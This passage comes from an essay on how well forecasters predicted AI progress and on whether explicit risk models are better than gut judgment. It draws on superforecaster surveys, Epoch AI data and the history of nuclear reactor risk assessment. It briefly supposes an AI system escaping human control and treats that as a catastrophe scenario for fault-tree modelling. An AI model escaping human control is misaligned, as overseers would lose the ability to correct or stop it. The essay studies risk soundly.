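| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four results was about 2 to 4 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But the same advances in language models probably explain all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

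Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better forecasts about AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

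The Institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula but none that it beat the trend formula.

This does compare an explicit method with human judgment, and it matches Tetlock's older finding that extrapolation beat most experts. But many of the questions were easy to forecast with formulas, because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also pools every topic, so it doesn't show whether trend lines were more accurate than people on AI. The no-change formula must have done badly on the AI questions, given how far the test scores rose.

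### Forecasts for a single year

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's forecasts of how AI would score on several tests at the end of 2025. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. The starting scores below include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
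|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were good on the whole. The survey didn't assign forecasters to different methods, but some of them explained their reasoning. The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks one cause was that people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

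On FrontierMath, an explicit argument predicted AI's score less accurately than the median of several hundred forecasts. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a system that could solve all but the research problems would score about 75%. But these levels didn't match how difficult the problems were for AI, partly because it could guess some answers using informal shortcuts. The comparison is a little unfair to the argument, since a median benefits from averaging across forecasters.

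Extending a trend also failed on one question. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, from about $6.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

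Forecasters made similar errors in an earlier contest. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that they underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power. So AI got more out of each unit of computation than people expected, which is also the main reason Cotra's dates were too late.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they don't, the experts usually expect faster progress. This is again a comparison between groups. Most of the survey's questions are still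 open, but some have been resolved.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, though a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

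In a rough comparison, the panel forecast slower growth in METR's time horizons than a trend line implied. In April 2026, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. If the horizon doubled every 170 days, the rate Redwood Research had used, it would reach about 4.2 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so most of the growth the experts expected for the year had happened within three weeks. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, had overestimated the pace of progress.

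The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In the Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities cited the record of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution, with or without AI, is about 8% in two years and 18% in five, so the median expert's forecasts were close to the base rate. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes.

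AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to an OpenAI announcement described by Quanta Magazine. One event can't show that 10% was a bad forecast. Some people also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, a reason unrelated to AI's mathematical ability. Still, although comparison classes worked well in the Good Judgment Project, the record here came from years when AI could contribute almost nothing.

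### When the wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers show that direct judgments can change greatly with how a question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some were randomly chosen to estimate when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The others were asked the same about every *task*, and gave a 50% chance by 2047.

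Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, let alone 69 years later. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But the groups were large and random, so the difference must come from the questions. The people asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of more obstacles. Many researchers probably had no settled date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

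This result comes from comparing tacit judgments with each other, so it can't show that a model would be more accurate. Putting both questions into one model would at least make the conflict visible. But Ruth's six inputs are also answers to questions, and she might give different numbers if someone reworded her premises.

Wording may matter even more for very small risks. In a survey of the public, quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The examples given with the odds may have caused some of the difference. An Institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament hadn't tested that.

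### Why these scores say little about catastrophe

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. But the Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The test was weak, as it had only 38 questions and many were unrelated to AI. Even so, these results don't support the claim that better forecasters were either more or less worried about AI than others.

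Asking more questions might not help much, because people who disagree about catastrophe often agree about the next few years. According to the tournament report, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect a test score of 80%, that result gives no reason to prefer either. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 had about the same forecasting scores as people who expected it later. Someone can predict rapid gains on tests and still think that test scores are a poor guide to real work.

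Epoch AI's survey included some questions more directly about risk, on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the same people had been much better at predicting test scores.

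Capability is also only one part of the argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the AI systems he worries about would be possible by 2070. If he became certain they would be and changed nothing else, his original estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070, and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same progress in AI.

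## What an explicit model gives other people

Nobody can score Ruth's forecast of an AI catastrophe in time to learn from the result, so anyone deciding how much to believe it has to look at her reasons. Her tree makes that easy because other people can see, check and dispute its steps.

A legible argument can still be wrong. In *Epistemic legibility* (2022), the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand compares two claims about England. One gives an exact figure for the country's GDP in 1700 and cites tax records as its source. This makes it very legible, but Van Nostrand typed the figure at random. The other claim, that England was historically rich, may well be true but gives a critic little to check.

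A claim can also be wrong and hard to check. Early in the Covid pandemic, American and international health authorities held that the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than five microns, but they didn't justify the claim. According to Van Nostrand, a researcher eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the five-micron figure. It probably came from studies of tuberculosis, whose germs have to get deeper into the lungs than most. If the authorities had named their source, other people could have found the mistake much sooner.

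### Arguing with Ruth and with Tomas

Someone who disagrees with Ruth can dispute the line they think is wrong, or substitute their own number and keep the rest. Two people with different totals can compare their trees to see where they disagree, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did. Outsiders can find mistakes that the author missed, as titotal did in the *AI 2027* timelines model.

A critic of Tomas's 10% has to guess every reason he might have for it and answer them all, and most people would rather not try. Van Nostrand worries that this penalizes clear arguments, which attract criticism that vague ones escape. An observer who only counted published objections might wrongly conclude that Ruth reasons worse than Tomas.

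Ruth's tree also leaves out things a reader needs. She put 60% on both line three and line five, but one might come from months of study and the other from a minute's thought. In a 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser recommends three habits that would help:

- start with a summary that links to the details
- indicate which considerations matter most
- say how confident you are in each major claim and what kind of support you have for it

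Muehlhauser calls this *reasoning transparency*. The support for a claim can be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, or a vague impression from conversations. In one example from his own work, he estimated the cost of some medical trials and admitted that the figures came from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

So Tomas can be transparent without building a model. He can say that his estimate rests on experience, describe it, and report how often similar hunches have turned out right. *Limits to legibility*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, recommends this kind of openness. In its example, someone doubts that a productivity system would help a particular person but can't explain why. The doubter can still say that the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that such feelings have been right more than half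 the time. A listener can then judge whether the experience is relevant, even though they can't check the reasoning.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry has tried for decades to quantify the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. In 1957 a study for the US government found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor each year. It admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, refuting the alarming 1957 study became a priority.

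The Commission then paid for a much more explicit estimate, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. The team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or doesn't. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves failed, so they could estimate the chance of a meltdown even though no large American power reactor had ever had one.

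The answer was one core melt in every 20,000 *reactor-years* (one reactor running for one year). With 100 reactors, the estimated chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people was one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. The team thought they probably hadn't overlooked any accident that would change the overall risk much.

Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. The data were often limited, and the study team had no good way to quantify *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several safety systems at once.

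An older calculation shows how much those can matter. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how General Electric estimated in 1966 that the annual chance of catastrophe was one in a million. Its reactors had three major subsystems, each expected to fail once in 100 years, and 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 is one in a million. But if one in ten failures of the first subsystem had a cause that also disabled the other two, the annual chance of catastrophe would be at least one in 1,000.

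The reviewers also found that the study's lack of clarity had severely hampered many attempts at peer review. Publishing a model therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check it. The study's summary, which was its most readable part, gave a more reassuring impression than the analysis justified.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But in the same statement it supported wider use of the method. Staff could still compare one reactor design with another, for instance, if they took the criticisms into account. They had also searched for past work that relied on the study and found three cases that needed another look. Tracing the influence of an expert's unexplained opinion would have been much harder.

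Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Official investigators called for more risk assessment, and the method regained support. In the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock argues that risk assessment became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were safe. It now plays a major role in regulation, where the NRC combines it with engineering judgment.

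### Predicted and actual accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts would be 0.76. Raju counts eight accidents that damaged a reactor core. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five, because it leaves out three smaller meltdowns in France and East Germany.

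| Source of the rate | Core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study's prediction | 5 |
| World record, Wheatley and colleagues' count | 33 |
| World record, Raju's count | 52 |
| Later NRC estimate for US reactors, 1969–79 | 230 |
| Recent US reactors, according to Wheatley and colleagues | below 10, perhaps 1 |
| Makers' estimates for three newer designs | 0.01 to 0.07 |

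The worldwide rate of core melts has been about seven to ten times what the study predicted, but the study covered only American reactors of the 1970s. About 100 such reactors running for 40 years would give 4,000 reactor-years, and at the study's rate we would expect 0.2 core melts in that time. There was one, at Three Mile Island. The chance of exactly one is 16% at the study's rate and 27% at a rate ten times higher, so we can't tell from the American record which rate is closer to the truth.

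Near-misses provide more data. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the chance that each one could have become a core-damage accident, add up those chances and divide by the reactor-years. For example, ten near-misses with a 1% chance each, in 1,000 reactor-years, imply a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. By this method, the study's prediction was much too low for the American reactors it described, which operated before Three Mile Island. Reactors became roughly a hundred times safer after the accident, and the prediction was close for those that came later. The near-miss estimates aren't fully independent of such models, however, since engineers use the models to judge how close each incident came to disaster.

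Raju uses the worldwide accident record to challenge the makers' much lower estimates, and the simplest version of his calculation gives a chance of only about 4 in 10²⁴ that the lowest estimate is right. The chance of a flaw in the comparison must be far higher than that. One possible flaw is that the makers' estimates were for new designs, while most of the accidents happened in old ones. Raju tries other assumptions, including rapid improvements in safety, and still can't reconcile the estimates with the record, but a new design could in principle improve safety more than he allows for.

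His argument about common causes is harder to dismiss. The Fukushima nuclear plant had 13 backup generators. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would have been about one in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. The Lewis group had been able to criticise the study's treatment of common causes more than thirty years earlier because the study showed how it combined its probabilities.

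Even today's models miss a lot. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models didn't capture 30% of the significant near-misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. More detail doesn't necessarily make a model easier to check. The model for Switzerland's Leibstadt plant has more than 10,000 pages of documentation, and only highly specialised experts can try to understand it fully.

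### From reactors to AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI developers to adopt similar methods. It defines *risk modelling* as building scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is.

They find that AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do. A test might show that a system can help write malicious software, but the harm also depends on who uses it, what they attack and whether the defences hold. Published scenarios usually cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leave out some of the steps between a capability and the harm. Demand for fuller models is growing, and AI companies that sign a European code of practice are already expected to model systemic risks.

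Touzet and colleagues also warn that published estimates tend to neglect connections between events. AI could easily have its own common-cause failures. For example, if competition led a company to rush a release, the same pressure could weaken its testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

Reactor engineers know what each pump is for and how often pumps fail. AI developers train their systems on data and can explain only a little of how the resulting systems work, so a fault tree for an AI system that escapes human control would rely heavily on opinions, as Ruth's does. Models of cyberattacks may rely on opinions less, since attacks are common enough to provide data for some of the steps.

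The reactor study gives Ruth a reason to publish even if her total is unreliable, because its list of ways a reactor could fail was useful when its overall number wasn't. Her list may also direct attention to a safeguard that nobody has tested. But engineers had a long record of component failures, and after Three Mile Island they could compare their diagrams with a real accident that left most of the plant's neighbours unharmed. Nobody can count on surviving a similar test of Ruth's last step.

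### Is the published reason the real one?

A reader can check Ruth's argument without knowing whether it is what convinced her. But to judge her reasoning by that argument, the reader has to assume it is what convinced her.

People are often wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by thinking of a plausible reason, and that this is why outsiders often guess the same explanations.

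Picking stockings is a quick, trivial decision, and Ruth may have better access to reasoning that she worked through on paper. She can truthfully say that 10.4% is the product of her six numbers. But she may not know why she put 50% on line four, and she could have come up with her explanation afterwards. Muehlhauser, who published his own probabilities that various animals are conscious, admits that he has limited access to why his brain produced those numbers.

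*Limits to legibility* compares human judgment to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, which it could display to anyone, and uses a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. Those estimates come from a huge number of games and are very hard to explain. Someone could still program AlphaGo to justify a move by displaying a few lines of play that happened to agree with the network. Those lines might be convincing, but they wouldn't be the main reason for the move.

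Kulveit worries that pressure to explain everything encourages such justifications and can lead people to abandon a good intuition after losing an argument about a bad explanation. This is a danger for a Go master, who has played thousands of games and seen who won. The worry is a weaker defence of Tomas's 10%, because he has had no such practice at predicting catastrophes.

People may also hide their reasons deliberately. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that demands for transparency push people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. If Ruth's main reason is that a colleague she trusts is frightened, she may leave it out because it would look weak in a published report.

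Researchers can use language models to compare the reasons predicted for a forecast with how the forecasts are later made. Reber and colleagues asked models to name in advance the factual questions that would decide a forecast. They then had a model make the forecast many times and looked for the questions it answered differently from one run to the next. For example, a model predicted that the forecast of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt would depend on whether the airline had enough cash. If the answer about cash is the same in every run, the forecasts must differ for another reason, such as how much weight each gives to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy.

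The researchers measured the match by pooling the two lists and grouping equivalent questions. For basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with the 39.2% that shuffling the list labels at random would have given. For events on Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The models did worse than chance because their predictions were consistently about different things from the later disagreements.

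The named factors may still have had an influence. If all the forecasts agree that an airline is short of cash, the shortage may be the main reason they are all high, but it wouldn't count as a deciding question in this experiment. The models that made the predictions were also fairly small, and on the Metaculus questions they didn't have the web pages that the forecasts drew on.

Ruth could try something similar by filling in her tree again every month without looking at the old numbers, then noting which estimates change. She could also imagine being convinced to cut line four from 50% to 10%, which would lower the product to about 2%. If she would still believe 10% overall, the tree isn't the main basis for her belief.

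### When models are cheap

In the economist Michael Spence's theory of *signalling*, from the 1970s, a visible action reveals a hidden quality when it is worth doing for people who have the quality but not for people who don't. Spence's main example was education, which can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches the workers nothing, as long as able people find it easier.

Suppose a writer would work up to ten hours to gain readers' trust. A careful reasoner can build a presentable model in five hours, while a careless one needs twenty. Only the careful reasoner will build one, so readers can infer that anyone who publishes a model is careful. If trust is worth 25 hours of work instead, both will publish. Both will also publish if trust is still worth ten hours but AI can draft the model for either of them in ten minutes, as it now can. In both cases the likelihood ratio,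 1.5 in the earlier example, falls to 1, and readers can't infer from a model whether its author is careful.

In practice a few people would still not publish a tree. If 95% of good reasoners and 90% of poor ones did, seeing Ruth's tree would raise an observer's estimate that she reasons well only from 50% to 51%. Seeing that Tomas had not published one would lower the estimate for him from 50% to 33%, since 5% of good reasoners and 10% of poor ones would not publish. But if the observer knows that Tomas has always worked without models, that habit is a simpler explanation for the missing tree than poor reasoning.

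Low-effort models can also look legible. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that begin with exact, well-referenced facts about the brain and end with vague claims about wellness. The references are real, but they don't support the claims about wellness. A model of AI risk could similarly include detailed evidence on the growth of computing power but rely on a guess for the chance that humans lose control.

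A reader who checks the important steps can still learn something about the author, because a careless reasoner is less likely to produce a model that passes. The reader can also learn from how the author responds to mistakes. Kaufman corrected his cryonics estimate, and the *AI 2027* team paid a critic for finding errors. An AI-drafted tree doesn't show how its author would respond to mistakes.

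### Numbers as a defence

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions often adopt strict quantitative methods because outsiders distrust their officials, who then need a procedure that looks impersonal. Experts with secure authority can rely on their own judgment. One of Porter's examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed formal rules for weighing costs and benefits as rival agencies and business interests opposed its dam and waterway projects.

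The Reactor Safety Study fits this pattern, because officials wanted numbers to answer critics of nuclear power. Similarly, an AI company accused of recklessness has a motive to publish a low estimate of risk, and a campaigner accused of scaremongering has a motive to publish a detailed model that gives a high estimate. In either case, the decision to use numbers may reflect pressure on the author rather than the quality of their reasoning.

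But a defensive model can still help others correct its author. The reactor study gave critics thousands of assumptions to examine, where the 1957 poll of experts had given them only a number. The regulator disowned the study's main result within four years.

That correction also depended on people with the time, skill and authority to make it. The Lewis group had official backing, whereas titotal examined the *AI 2027* model in their spare time. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require AI developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave it to policymakers to set those limits.
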